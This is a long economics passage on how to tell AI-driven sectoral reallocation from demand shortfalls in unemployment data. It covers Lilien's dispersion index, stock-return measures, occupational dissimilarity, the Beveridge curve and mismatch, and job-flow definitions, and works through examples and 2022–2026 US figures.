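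In an earlier version of the work, *Cyclical Unemployment* (1984), Abraham and Katz tested whether changes in total output alone were enough to explain the data. They built a model of the 11 sectors in which only total output moved employment around its trends, and fed in actual US output from 1950 to 1982. The simulated index had a correlation of 0.29 with the unemployment rate, compared with 0.28 in the real data. The match doesn't prove that demand was responsible, but Lilien's correlation would have appeared even without sectoral shocks.

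An AI investment bust would produce the same false signal, because construction firms and equipment makers would lay people off while hospitals kept hiring. A forecaster watching for AI-driven reallocation might well take the jump in the index as confirmation.

### Two ways to tell the explanations apart

Vacancies offer one test. They should rise along with dispersion under reallocation, since growing sectors have jobs to fill, and fall as dispersion rises in a demand shortfall. (The Beveridge curve describes the second pattern, in which unemployment and vacancies move in opposite directions.)

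The United States had no continuous national vacancy data at the time, so Abraham and Katz used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 big-city newspapers, divided by payroll employment. They substituted this ratio for unemployment in Lilien's equation. A one-standard-deviation rise in dispersion was associated with a fall of about 9% in advertising.

Newspaper advertisements are an imperfect measure of vacancies, but their flaws probably don't explain the result. Manufacturing accounted for 24% of employment in 1975 but only 14% of the advertisements in a sample of 12 cities, so a shift of jobs from factories to services should have increased advertising. In Britain, which had vacancy data, greater dispersion across 24 sectors also went with fewer vacancies between 1961 and 1981. That estimate was statistically significant in the preferred version but not in the other.

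The vacancy test distinguishes pure reallocation from a pure demand shortfall, but AI may cause a mix of the two. Abraham and Katz note that unemployment caused by sectoral shifts could reduce total spending, so that vacancies would rise by less than unemployment. If spending dropped enough, vacancies might even fall. The test could therefore miss reallocation when AI layoffs lead to further layoffs through lost customers, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument. Falling vacancies are good evidence of a demand shortfall, but weaker evidence that AI did not start it.

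The other test, which appears only in the 1984 version by Abraham and Katz, is whether dispersion follows the level of unemployment or its change. In the two-sector example, suppose output growth returns to trend after the slump. The index returns to 1 immediately, while unemployment stays a point higher because output has not caught up. The index should therefore follow the *change* in unemployment if demand is the cause, and the level if sectoral shifts are.

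In annual data for 1948 to 1980, Abraham and Katz found that dispersion was about 0.7 points higher for each point that unemployment rose over the year. Once they controlled for that change, the level of unemployment made no significant difference. This is less convincing than the vacancy evidence, because a single burst of reallocation would also raise dispersion in the year it happened and leave unemployment high for some time afterwards. They acknowledged that a sectoral explanation could conceivably fit the result, but thought demand was much more probable.

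### Removing the business cycle from the index

One fix is to estimate how much of each sector's growth comes from the economy as a whole and compute dispersion from the rest. Lilien tried this in a second 1982 paper. Abraham and Katz did something similar with 29 sectors and reached a different conclusion.

Removing only the effect of unexpected money growth left dispersion that seemed important, since a rise of one standard deviation went with almost a full percentage point more unemployment. But all 29 of the leftover growth rates were positively correlated with their average, which suggested that some other influence on total demand was still in the data. Removing that common movement too shrank the effect to less than 0.3 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. On those estimates, dispersion alone would have moved unemployment within a range of 0.8 points from 1958 to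 1980, compared with an actual range of 5 points.

The common movement may include some real reallocation. If shrinking sectors lay people off before growing sectors hire them, average employment growth dips, and the correction wrongly attributes the dip to demand. Abraham and Katz thought this would matter only if sectoral shocks kept recurring in the same pattern, which they considered unlikely. AI could produce such a pattern by reducing work in publishing, software and business services quarter after quarter. If the replacement jobs arrive late, the correction could remove much of the reallocation the forecaster is trying to detect.

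### Using stock prices instead of employment

Differences between industries' stock returns might measure lasting shifts and be less affected by the business cycle than differences in employment growth, because stock prices reflect investors' expectations. A temporary slump in car sales has little effect on a car company's long-run profits, so it should not move the share price much. News that people will permanently buy fewer cars should move it at once, well before the company has finished cutting jobs.

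*Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* (Brainard and Cutler, 1990) builds an index on this principle for the postwar United States. *Sectoral Shifts and Unemployment in Interwar Britain* (Brainard, 1992) explains how such a measure works. A regression estimates how each industry's return usually responds to the return on the whole market, and the part the market does not explain is the industry's "excess return". The index for a given year is the variance of these excess returns across industries, weighted by each industry's share of employment.

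Brainard and Cutler found that reallocation explained about 40% of US unemployment on average, but that cyclical shocks better explained much of the variation over time. Both can be true because an average share can be large without changing much from year to year. If unemployment averages 6% and moves between industries account for a steady 2.4 points of it, a rise from 5% to 8% in a recession must have mostly other causes. Reallocation also accounted for a relatively large share of long spells of unemployment, which makes sense because people who have to change industry usually need longer to find work. The published version, *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* (Brainard and Cutler 1993), again attributes only a moderate share of the fluctuations to reallocation on average, but a substantial share in several episodes.

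A later study, Loungani and Trehan's *Explaining Unemployment*, gives it somewhat more weight. The study used data on 121 industries up to 1995 and controlled for output, interest rates and the level of the stock market. Dispersion in stock returns accounted for roughly 30% of fluctuations in unemployment over three to five years, compared with 40% to 50% for the Fed's interest rate. It mattered most in the recession of 1974–75 and only modestly in 1990. Output growth helped predict dispersion in employment, as one would expect if Abraham and Katz were right, but it did not help predict dispersion in stock returns.

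Loungani and Trehan also pointed out that in Brainard and Cutler's own equations, the stock-return index was no longer significant, even at the 20% level, once the market return and past unemployment were included. So the estimated contribution of reallocation depends on which other variables are in the equation.

The choice of index changed the conclusion about interwar Britain. Unemployment averaged 10.6% from 1921 to 1938, while the old export industries declined and newer ones such as cars and chemicals grew. Crafts and colleagues had used dispersion in employment and found that sectoral shifts had little independent importance. Brainard, using an index built from the share prices of 103 companies in 11 industries, attributed between a quarter and a third of average unemployment to sectoral shifts, and about half of its variation. Unemployment rose one to two years after the index did.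 If the index still works, a similar lag would make it useful for forecasting AI's effects.

### When a few AI companies dominate the market

Loungani and Trehan's measure may be unreliable when a group of companies has a huge market value and few employees. It uses each industry's deviation from the S&P 500, a US share index that gives the most valuable companies the most weight, but it weights the industries by employment. Those companies can therefore move the index a lot while counting for little in the employment weights.

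Suppose AI companies employ 5% of workers and make up 35% of the market's value. In one year, their shares rise by 40% and every other industry's shares rise by 5%. The market return is then about 17%, so all the other industries appear to lag by 12 points, and the index is 13 points. If AI companies made up only 5% of the market's value, the same returns would give an index of 7.6 points. The industries' prospects are the same in both cases, and the industries that employ the other 95% of workers do not diverge from one another in either.

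A forecaster can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by measuring deviations from the employment-weighted average return, which gives 7.6 in both cases. The forecaster can then recompute the index without the AI companies to see how much remains.

Brainard's regression has the opposite weakness. If news about AI drives the whole market for several years, the regression will gradually classify that news as a market-wide influence and remove it from the excess returns. This may remove some of the news that investors use to judge which industries will shrink.

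A more basic problem is that AI can raise profits by reducing employment. Brainard assumes a stable relationship between an industry's demand for labor and its demand for capital, so that an industry whose returns improve will want more workers, or at least respond as it did before. Now suppose an insurer's shares rise by 20% because it can handle claims with half the staff, and a software company's shares rise by 20% because it has more orders and is hiring. The two returns are identical, so the index is zero, even though workers need to move from one company to the other. The index could also rise with little lasting change in where people work if investors are wrong about AI and share prices diverge on the way up and again in the crash.

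A high reading of the index during an AI boom is still a reason to look at particular industries, but it does not measure how much unemployment reallocation will cause.

### Waiting for the lasting part of the change

Another way to fix the measure is to keep the employment data but focus on slow changes in each sector's share of jobs. Neumann and Topel (1991), in *Employment Risk, Diversification, and Unemployment*, studied US states since 1950 and found that permanent changes in the sector mix led to temporary changes in unemployment. They also found that the same national disturbance affects states differently depending on their industries, which is Abraham and Katz's point applied to states. States with more diversified employers tended to have lower unemployment, because workers could move to a sector that was doing better.

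In the two-sector example, services and manufacturing each start with 50% of jobs. If a slump year is followed by a boom year, manufacturing ends with 48.97% of jobs, compared with 49.01% after two normal years. The annual index falls from 2.5 to 0.5 in the first case and stays at 1 in the second, but the change in shares over the two years is almost identical. Measuring lasting changes, by comparing averages over several years, removes most of the cyclical effect.

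Averaging employment shares over several years delays the measurement. A forecaster who in late 2026 wanted to compare the years before and after some recent advance in AI would need data that did not exist yet. The averages are therefore a poor early warning, though they are good for establishing afterwards how much reallocation took place.

### Occupations and the dissimilarity index

All of these measures divide the economy by industry, but AI affects particular kinds of work, such as bookkeeping, that are found in many industries. If every industry let go of half its bookkeepers and hired the same number of workers in other occupations, no industry would grow or shrink, and Lilien's index would be zero. Economists therefore also track the mix of occupations.

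A common measure is the dissimilarity index. Take each occupation's share of employment at a starting date and at a later date, and add up the absolute changes. Then halve the total, because any share that one occupation gains is a share that others have lost:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ⱼ,later − *s*ⱼ,start|

Suppose bookkeepers go from 10% of workers to 8%, care workers from 15% to 18%, and everyone else from 75% to 74%. The index is ½(2 + 3 + 1) = 3%. That is also the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

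The Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, has compared how the occupational mix changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how it changed in the early years of the computer and of the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the researchers' summary of their first report, covers 33 months of data. The mix had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT came out, so AI was probably not the main reason. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had also stayed steady.

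The Budget Lab's later updates in 2026 reached similar conclusions. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reports that in February the Lab still found that the pace of change had not increased enough to signal a massive shift. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the June update found a stable rate of movement between occupations and only a modest effect of AI on employment, similar to the effects of computers and the internet.

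This is reasonable evidence against a very large and rapid reallocation by mid-2026. The comparison with earlier technologies is only partly reassuring, because computers eventually changed the occupational mix a great deal, and AI could do the same after a similar start. The change could also come faster, since Brookings considers firms redesigning whole workflows a bigger risk to jobs than the early use of chatbots.

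The objection to Lilien's index also applies to the dissimilarity index, which changes with the business cycle. In the two-sector example, its one-year value is 0.5% in a normal year, 1.3% in the slump and 0.2% in the boom. Construction workers and waiters lose jobs faster than nurses in a recession, so the occupational mix changes even if technology doesn't. A comparison of the years after 2022 with an earlier period therefore has to allow for where each fell in the business cycle.

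Sampling error also inflates the index, because the formula adds up absolute values and random errors therefore don't cancel out. If there were 200 occupations of equal size and nothing in the economy had changed, two separate random samples of 60,000 workers would still produce an index of about 3%. Averaging a year of monthly samples could reduce that to roughly 1%, if each month's sample were independent. By comparison, if an occupation with 1% of all workers lost a fifth of them to AI, and employment in the other occupations grew to make up the loss, the index would rise by only 0.2%. A disastrous loss for one occupation would therefore be hardly visible in the total. The Brookings article accepts this limitation and says that its findings are consistent with research suggesting that AI is already contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers.

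The Budget Lab's researchers found little correlation between the jobs AI could in theory affect and the tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for, mostly coding and writing. If AI adoption is concentrated in a few of the exposed jobs, grouping jobs by exposure could hide a decline in those few, because total employment in the group could stay steady.

### Changes inside jobs, and people who leave them

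The occupational mix can also stay the same while the work within occupations changes. If software takes over entering invoices and bookkeepers spend their time chasing late payers instead, their share of employment may not change. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) measures how distinctive each occupation's tasks are, and finds that this changed substantially between 1977 and 2018, by different amounts and in different directions across 12 major groups. Official lists of occupations change much more slowly, so a job can keep its name and category long after its tasks have changed. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) reports that 96% of the occupations in the European Union's classification did not change between 2018 and 2022, nor did 90% of those in China's between 2015 and 2022. A worker whose tasks change has not lost her job, which may limit unemployment, but her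 wage could still fall.

A more serious limitation of the dissimilarity index for diagnosing unemployment is that it doesn't show what happens to people who leave an occupation. Suppose that 10 of 100 workers are bookkeepers and 15 are care workers, and that 2 of the bookkeepers lose their jobs. If both become care workers, the index is 2.0% and nobody is unemployed. If neither finds another job, 2 people are unemployed, but the index is slightly lower, at 1.8%, because it covers only people in work.

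The Budget Lab partly fills this gap by looking at the unemployed separately. Its first report found no upward trend in the AI exposure of unemployed people's previous jobs, and both 2026 updates found that people from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed longer. A fuller answer requires following individuals from job to job and measuring how much their chances of being hired differ.

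## Job vacancies, the Beveridge curve and mismatch

People who lose their jobs can find new ones only if employers are hiring, which is why Abraham and Katz used vacancies to check whether dispersion came from reallocation. When economists plot the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate, they usually get a downward-sloping curve, called the Beveridge curve. It is named after the British economist William Beveridge, who argued in 1944 that changes in the demand for workers cause most fluctuations in unemployment. Beveridge never drew the curve, and Elsby, Michaels and Ratner, in *The Beveridge Curve*, credit the first plot to Dow and Dicks-Mireaux in 1958.

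### Deriving the curve

The flow equation behind the steady-state unemployment rate, *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, treats the job-finding rate *f* as given, but *f* depends on how many vacancies there are. Economists describe that dependence with a matching function. If *v* is the number of vacancies and *u* the number of unemployed people, both as shares of the labor force, then the number of unemployed people hired each month is

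*h* = *A* *v*^α *u*^(1−α).

*A* is matching efficiency, which is higher when the same numbers of job seekers and vacancies produce more hires. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly hiring responds to vacancies. Dividing hires by *u* gives the job-finding rate, *f* = *A*(*v*/*u*)^α. The ratio *v*/*u* is *market tightness*, the number of vacancies per unemployed person.

Putting this into the flow equation and rearranging gives the Beveridge curve:

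*v*^α *u*^(1−α) / (1 − *u*) = *s*/*A*.

If *s* and *A* stay the same, unemployment must rise as vacancies fall. With α at 0.5, *s* at 1.5% and *A* at 0.3, unemployment is 4.0% when vacancies are 5.8%, 4.8% when they are also 4.8%, 6.0% when they are 3.7%, and 8.0% when they are 2.6%. A one-point fall in vacancies therefore raises unemployment much more when the labor market is slack than when it is tight.

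### Moving along the curve, or moving the curve

The formula gives every combination of *u* and *v* that could last. Which one occurs depends on how many vacancies employers post at a given unemployment rate, which changes with their sales prospects. In a demand shortfall they post fewer, and the economy moves down the curve. If reallocation becomes harder, because the available jobs are in other towns or need other skills, *A* falls and the curve shifts outward.

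The table uses the same values of *s* and *f* as the markets with 4.8% and 5.7% unemployment in the first section, and adds vacancies.

| Case | *s* | *A* | *f* | Unemployment | Vacancies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1.5% | 0.30 | 30% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Demand shortfall | 1.5% | 0.30 | 25% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| Harder reallocation | 1.5% | 0.25 | 25% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| More separations | 1.8% | 0.30 | 30% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

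The demand shortfall and the harder reallocation have the same unemployment, separation and job-finding rates, so only vacancy data distinguish them. In a mixed case, the vacancy rate might stay at 4.8% while unemployment rises to 5.7%. Matching efficiency would then have fallen by about 9%, and lower tightness would account for the rest of the drop in the job-finding rate.

The table assumes that employers keep posting one vacancy per job seeker when hiring gets harder. They may post fewer, since a vacancy that takes longer to fill is worth less to them. Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts*, show that if the curve moves outward while employers cut back on posting, unemployment can rise a lot while vacancies hardly change. They conclude that data on unemployment and vacancies alone cannot explain why the curve has moved, and that data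 on worker flows are also needed.

### Other reasons the curve moves

More separations shift the Beveridge curve outward whether or not people have trouble changing occupations. From 1970 the US curve moved right by about 3 percentage points of unemployment, stayed there through most of the 1980s, and by the 2000s was to the left of where it started. Barlevy and colleagues attribute this mainly to who was in the labor force. Baby boomers were young in the 1970s and changed jobs often, and many women were entering or re-entering work. As both groups settled into steadier jobs, fewer people became unemployed each month. Layoffs at the start of a recession also raise separations, so a demand shortfall can push the curve outward for a short time.

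Lower search effort has the same effect as lower matching efficiency. If unemployed people send out half as many applications, vacancies take longer to fill. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes the economist Nick Bunker, who traced most of the Beveridge curve's shift after the 2007–09 recession to long-term unemployment. One explanation he cites is that extended unemployment insurance kept people in the labor force who would otherwise have stopped looking.

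Employers can also search less hard. A restaurant with an open position might advertise it in one place instead of five, or hold out for a candidate with more experience. Bunker cites research by Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger that found a decline in this "recruiting intensity" and concluded that the official openings rate overstated how hard employers were looking. Employers have less reason to hurry when sales are weak, so a demand shortfall could lower measured matching efficiency, and a forecaster might mistake that for a sign that reallocation has become harder.

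Online advertising has made posting a job cheap, which could shift the Beveridge curve in either direction. It should help people find jobs faster, which would move the curve inward, but Barlevy and colleagues note that the curve has shown no inward trend over the past century despite better search technology. Cheap postings also let employers leave up advertisements for jobs they are in no hurry to fill. If one in ten advertised jobs were like this, the vacancy count would be 11% too high and measured matching efficiency about 5% too low, even if the workers had not changed.

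People who already have jobs compete with the unemployed for vacancies. When a nurse leaves one hospital for another, the first hospital posts her old job, so more switching means more vacancies at any given unemployment rate. Barlevy and colleagues think workers' eagerness to switch jobs drove the most recent shifts in the Beveridge curve that they studied, up to 2023.

### Loops in recoveries

The curve shows where unemployment eventually settles, but unemployment adjusts more slowly than vacancies, which employers can post or withdraw within days. Suppose that spending recovers in the economy with 8.0% unemployment and 2.6% vacancies, and vacancies jump to 4.8%. Unemployment will eventually return to 4.8%, but it is still 6.8% after three months and 6.0% after six. Plotted on a chart, those months lie well to the right of the curve and look like an outward shift, although *s* and *A* never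 changed.

In a downturn, vacancies drop before unemployment has risen much, so the points lie to the left of the curve. With unemployment on the horizontal axis, the economy traces a counterclockwise loop over a full cycle.

A paper by Peter Diamond and Ayşegül Şahin, covered in the Wall Street Journal's *Peter Diamond Thinks the Beveridge Curve Might Not Tell Us Much* (2014), examined the US curve since 1950 and found that outward shifts were common in recoveries. A shift did not predict whether unemployment would be higher or lower at the end of the expansion than at the end of the previous one.

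Slow adjustment explains only part of the curve's movement after 2009, however. Ahn and Crane (2020), in *Dynamic Beveridge Curve Accounting*, found that slow adjustment and lower matching efficiency both pushed the curve outward after 2010, while a lower separation rate pulled it inward.

### Counting the hires lost to mismatch

Matching efficiency is the part of hiring that the numbers of job seekers and vacancies don't explain, so it could fall for any of the reasons above. One reason is *mismatch*, which means that job seekers are distributed across sectors or occupations differently from vacancies. Economists can measure mismatch separately.

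The idea predates the index. In 1966 Jacob Mincer suggested plotting vacancies against unemployment across towns, industries or occupations at a single moment. If the towns with the most unemployed people also have the most vacancies, the unemployed are in the right places, but if those towns have the fewest, people would have to move to find work and unemployment is at least partly structural. In 1987 Jackman and Roper formalized this in a model of many separate labor markets. They showed that total hires are highest when every market has the same ratio of vacancies to unemployed people, and proposed indexes of how far an economy is from that point. Economists were then trying to explain why European unemployment stayed so high, and a 1991 collection of studies edited by Padoa-Schioppa concluded that mismatch was not an important reason.

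Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, revived the approach with much better vacancy data. In its simplest form, their index is

*M* = 1 − Σ (*v*ᵢ/*v*)^α (*u*ᵢ/*u*)^(1−α),

where *v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the vacancies and job seekers in sector *i*. If every sector has the same matching efficiency, total hires equal (1 − *M*) times what they would be with job seekers distributed in proportion to vacancies. *M* is therefore the share of hires lost.

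Suppose, for example, that two sectors have 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies between them, with α at 0.5 and *A* at 0.3. The job seekers are split 50/50 and the vacancies 80/20. The two terms are √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632 and √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316, so *M* is 1 − 0.949, or about 5%. The sectors hire 19.0 and 9.5 job seekers a month, 28.5 in total. If 30 job seekers moved from the second sector to the first, their split would match that of the vacancies, and employers would hire 30 a month.

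In this example, three in ten job seekers are in the wrong sector, but only one hire in twenty is lost. The effect on unemployment also looks modest at first. With *s* at 1.5%, unemployment rises from 4.8% to 5.0% if there is still one vacancy per job seeker. It rises to 5.2% if the number of vacancies stays fixed, because people who aren't hired this month compete for the same vacancies next month.

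Şahin and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because they compare the actual economy with one in which job seekers can switch sectors instantly and at no cost, which no policy could achieve. Broad categories, however, can lower the estimates. Merging the two sectors in the example would reduce the index to zero even though nobody had moved. Very fine categories are unreliable because the household survey includes too few unemployed people to fill them.

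The household survey records an unemployed person's last job, not the sector she is trying to enter, as *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor Reallocation* (Pilossoph, 2012) points out. A bookkeeper who has sent twenty applications to hospitals still counts as a bookkeeper, which overstates mismatch. A graduate looking for her first job has no previous occupation, so if AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, a mismatch index based on last jobs could miss many of the people affected.

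### Was US unemployment structural after 2009?

The US unemployment rate rose from 4.6% in 2006 to 10% in October 2009, and three years later it was still about 8%. Layoffs returned to normal quickly, but the job-finding rate stayed low. Vacancies recovered while unemployment remained high, so the Beveridge curve shifted outward. Economists at the time calculated that the old curve implied an unemployment rate 2 to 3 percentage points lower for the same number of vacancies.

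Some policymakers took this as evidence of a structural problem. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued in 2010 that monetary policy could do little about much of the unemployment because the Fed could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers. Charles Plosser, then president of the Philadelphia Fed, made a similar argument in 2011. The hypothesis was reasonable, since construction and manufacturing accounted for 54% of the 7.4 million jobs lost in the recession, while health care had kept growing. House prices had also collapsed, so homeowners might have turned down jobs elsewhere to avoid selling at a loss.

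Şahin and colleagues tested the mismatch explanation with official vacancy data for 17 industries and a database of online job advertisements that covered detailed occupations and places. Mismatch across industries accounted for 0.75 points of the 5.4-point rise in unemployment, or 14%, and mismatch across detailed occupations for 1.6 points, or 30%. They concluded that mismatch explained at most a third of the rise. Mismatch between places played no apparent role, which counts against the theory about homeowners. Including people who had given up looking for work made little difference.

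The "at most a third" estimate comes from the basic version of the calculation. In an extension, employers post some of their vacancies in declining sectors because job seekers there are plentiful and easy to hire, which leaves fewer vacancies where they would do the most good. This effect added as much as half a percentage point. If all of it is added to the original 1.6 points, mismatch could account for 39% of the rise in unemployment. Mismatch was largest among college graduates and smallest among people who had not finished high school, which would also be plausible if AI reduced office work.

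Mismatch rose during the recession and then fell steadily throughout 2010. It had also risen and fallen, less sharply, around 2001. If employers had permanently changed the kinds of workers they wanted, mismatch would probably not have fallen so soon. The pattern suggests that the slump caused much of the mismatch by hitting construction harder than health care, as in Abraham and Katz's explanation of dispersion.

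Pilossoph asked instead whether the construction bust raised unemployment by forcing more people to change sector. In her model, people who move to another sector spend extra time out of work first, and people move in both directions even in normal times. Suppose that 10 unemployed people a month leave construction for other work, 10 come the other way, and moving takes each of them two extra months. At any time, 40 people are unemployed because they are moving. If 13 leave and 7 enter in a bust, construction loses a net 6 people a month, but 20 people a month are still moving and 40 are still unemployed because of it.

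Her estimates for the 2008 recession look much like this. The flow out of construction increased, the flow into it decreased, and the divergence between the two sectors hardly raised unemployment. Obstacles to moving between sectors accounted for about 10% of all unemployment, but they had mattered before the recession too. She considers that 10% a lower bound, because the model treats everything outside construction as a single sector.

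The argument applies to AI only within limits. If bookkeeping shrinks gradually, the decline can come from fewer people entering, and few bookkeepers need to leave. Once nobody enters, further cuts have to come from people leaving. With 30 leaving and none entering, the number of people unemployed because of moving rises from 40 to 60. Pilossoph's model also leaves out people joining the labor force, so it cannot be used to study what happens to graduates who would have become bookkeepers and now need other work.

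Unemployment fell to 3.5% by late 2019, while inflation was mostly below the Fed's 2% target. Spending had been able to create jobs for nearly all the people whose unemployment had been considered structural. Kocherlakota had changed his mind by September 2012, when he proposed keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5%.

The later fall in unemployment does not prove that nobody was mismatched in 2010, because some construction workers may have retrained since then. Barlevy and colleagues still attribute part of the curve's shift to mismatch, along with weaker recruiting and long-term unemployment. They describe the shift as persistent, but unemployment reached a fifty-year low anyway. After an outward shift, it takes more vacancies to reach a given unemployment rate, and employers will post them if there is enough spending.

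### From the 2022 peak to late 2026

US job openings reached a record 12.1 million in March 2022, about two for every unemployed person (Fortune, 2025). The openings rate was 7.5% that month. This official rate is openings divided by the sum of jobs and openings, so it is close to *v* but not identical. The rate fell to a low of 4.0% in December 2025 and recovered to 4.6% in October 2026, the highest since May 2024 (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). There were 7.739 million openings in October (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting*, 2026), or about 1.1 for each of the 6.9 million people unemployed in November (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

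The table compares the actual unemployment rate with the rate the formula would predict if the curve had not moved since the date in the row above. It shows predictions for α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 because estimates of α generally fall between those values.

| Month | Openings rate | Actual unemployment | Predicted, α = 0.3 | Predicted, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | 7.5% | 3.6% | – | – |
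| December 2025 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| October 2026 | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

From 2022 to 2025, job openings nearly halved while the unemployment rate rose by less than a percentage point. This is partly because the Beveridge curve is steep when unemployment is low. The rest is an inward shift of the curve, whereas harder reallocation would shift it outward. A likely reason for the inward shift is that workers became less interested in changing jobs, since the share who quit each month fell from about 3% in early 2022 to 2.1% in October 2026. AI could have been pushing the curve outward over the same years, with a larger inward movement hiding the effect.

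During 2026 the economy moved back up the curve, with more vacancies and less unemployment, as it would in a modest recovery in demand. The curve shifted outward by at most 0.2 points, and only if α is 0.5. Survey errors could easily account for that, because the October openings figure is preliminary and the Bureau revised August's by 111,000.

The totals hide large changes between industries. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which compares September 2026 with a year earlier. The last two columns show hires during the month divided by openings at the end of the month.

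| Industry | Openings, Sept. 2025 | Openings, Sept. 2026 | Hires per opening, 2025 | Hires per opening, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 7,169,000 | 7,523,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Manufacturing | 389,000 | 584,000 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Construction | 206,000 | 298,000 | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| Finance and insurance | 257,000 | 289,000 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Professional and business services | 1,267,000 | 1,310,000 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
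| Hotels and restaurants | 989,000 | 659,000 | 0.77 | 1.33 |

Openings grew fastest in manufacturing and construction, which is consistent with the boom in AI investment. Finance and insurance is harder to interpret because it had more openings than a year before but made about a third fewer hires. Its employers may have wanted skills that applicants lacked, or they may have been in no hurry to hire. Irwin reports that in October openings rose by another 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both of which seem especially vulnerable to AI. The increase in finance, more than half in one month, is probably partly noise, and the openings may not lead to hires.

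A stable curve also doesn't rule out a fall in matching efficiency. The curve's position depends only on the ratio of the separation rate *s* to matching efficiency *A*, so a fall in one can offset a fall in the other. If *A* drops from 0.30 to 0.25 and *s* from 1.5% to 1.25%, the curve doesn't move and unemployment can stay at 4.8%. If separations then return to 1.5%, unemployment rises to 5.7% even with the same number of vacancies per job seeker.

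Something like this may have been happening in 2026. Layoffs were at 1% a month, close to historic lows, and hiring was weak. Berger (2026), in *JOLTS Preview (September)*, estimates that the business cycle explains only 0.1 percentage points of the decline in the monthly hiring rate since spring 2023. He finds no clear cyclical cause for another 0.4 to 0.5 points, but hesitates to call them structural. Some of that unexplained decline must reflect fewer people switching jobs, which lowers total hires without necessarily making it harder for the unemployed to find work.

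Part of the movement to the left is less encouraging, because it came from a labor force that Rainey reports shrank by 1 million in the year to November. If all of those people had stayed and not found work, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. Openings and unemployment would then both have been higher than in December 2025, which is the pattern of an outward shift. This assumption is extreme, because many people leave the labor force to retire or study.

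The most direct estimate of AI's contribution comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), by Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board. They extended Jackman and Roper's model from differences between sectors to differences between individuals in their chances of being hired. Those chances have become more unequal since the end of 2022, mostly along lines of AI exposure and adoption, and tightness for the most exposed group is still below its pre-pandemic level. They calculate that large language models had raised structural unemployment by 0.1 to 0.15 points. An effect that small would not be visible in the Beveridge curve, because the choice of α alone changes the predicted unemployment rate for October 2026 by 0.2 points.

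## Job creation and destruction at employers

Job-flow data cover the jobs that employers have actually added or cut, whereas vacancies are jobs they hope to fill. The data track each workplace separately, so they also capture jobs moving between employers in the same industry. If one insurer cuts 500 claims handlers and a rival adds 500, employment in insurance does not change, and neither does Lilien's index, but job-flow data show 500 jobs destroyed and 500 created.

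### How economists measure job flows

The standard definitions come from Davis and Haltiwanger (1991), *Gross Job Creation, Gross Job Destruction and Employment Reallocation*. They define a workplace's size *x* as the average of its employment at the start and end of a period, and its growth rate *g* as the change in employment divided by *x*. A café that goes from 10 staff to 11 grows by 1/10.5, or 9.5%, and if it goes back to 10 it shrinks by 9.5%. Ordinary percentages would give a rise of 10% and a fall of 9.1%, as if the café had ended up larger. Economists therefore call *g* the symmetric growth rate. It also works for workplaces that open (always +200%) or close (always −200%), whereas the ordinary growth rate of a new café is undefined because its starting employment is zero.

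If *X* is the combined size of all workplaces, the measures are:

- Job creation *C* is the sum of (*x*/*X*)*g* over all growing and new workplaces.
- Job destruction *D* is the sum of (*x*/*X*)|*g*| over all shrinking and closing workplaces.
- Net growth is *C* − *D*.
- Total job reallocation is *C* + *D*.
- Excess job reallocation is *C* + *D* − |*C* − *D*|, which always equals twice the smaller of *C* and *D*.

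Suppose a town's office shrinks from 60 jobs to 50, its hospital grows from 34 to 42, a travel agency with 8 jobs closes and a café opens with 6. The town goes from 102 jobs to 98, so the average is 100 and each job counts as 1%. Creation is 14%, destruction is 18% and net growth is −4%. Total reallocation is 32%. The net loss of four jobs required only 4 points of that, so excess reallocation is 28%.

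Job flows also put upper and lower limits on how many people had to move into, out of or between jobs. If 14 of the 18 people who lost jobs took the 14 new ones, 18 people moved. If newcomers took all the new jobs, 32 people moved.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers 9.5 million private workplaces and uses the same definitions every quarter. It draws on records employers file for unemployment insurance, so it has no sampling error.

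### Three quarters that net growth can confuse

The table shows three hypothetical quarters in an economy with 100 jobs.

| Quarter | Creation | Destruction | Net growth | Total reallocation | Excess reallocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Churn with growth | 9 | 8 | +1 | 17 | 16 |
| Demand shortfall | 5 | 8 | −3 | 13 | 10 |
| Freeze | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Net growth in the first and last rows differs by one job, and a news report might well describe both labor markets as steady. But they are very different for someone looking for work, because employers in the frozen economy create little more than half as many jobs. Excess reallocation differs between these two quarters but is the same in the freeze and the shortfall, because employers create five jobs in each. A forecaster therefore needs to see creation and destruction separately.

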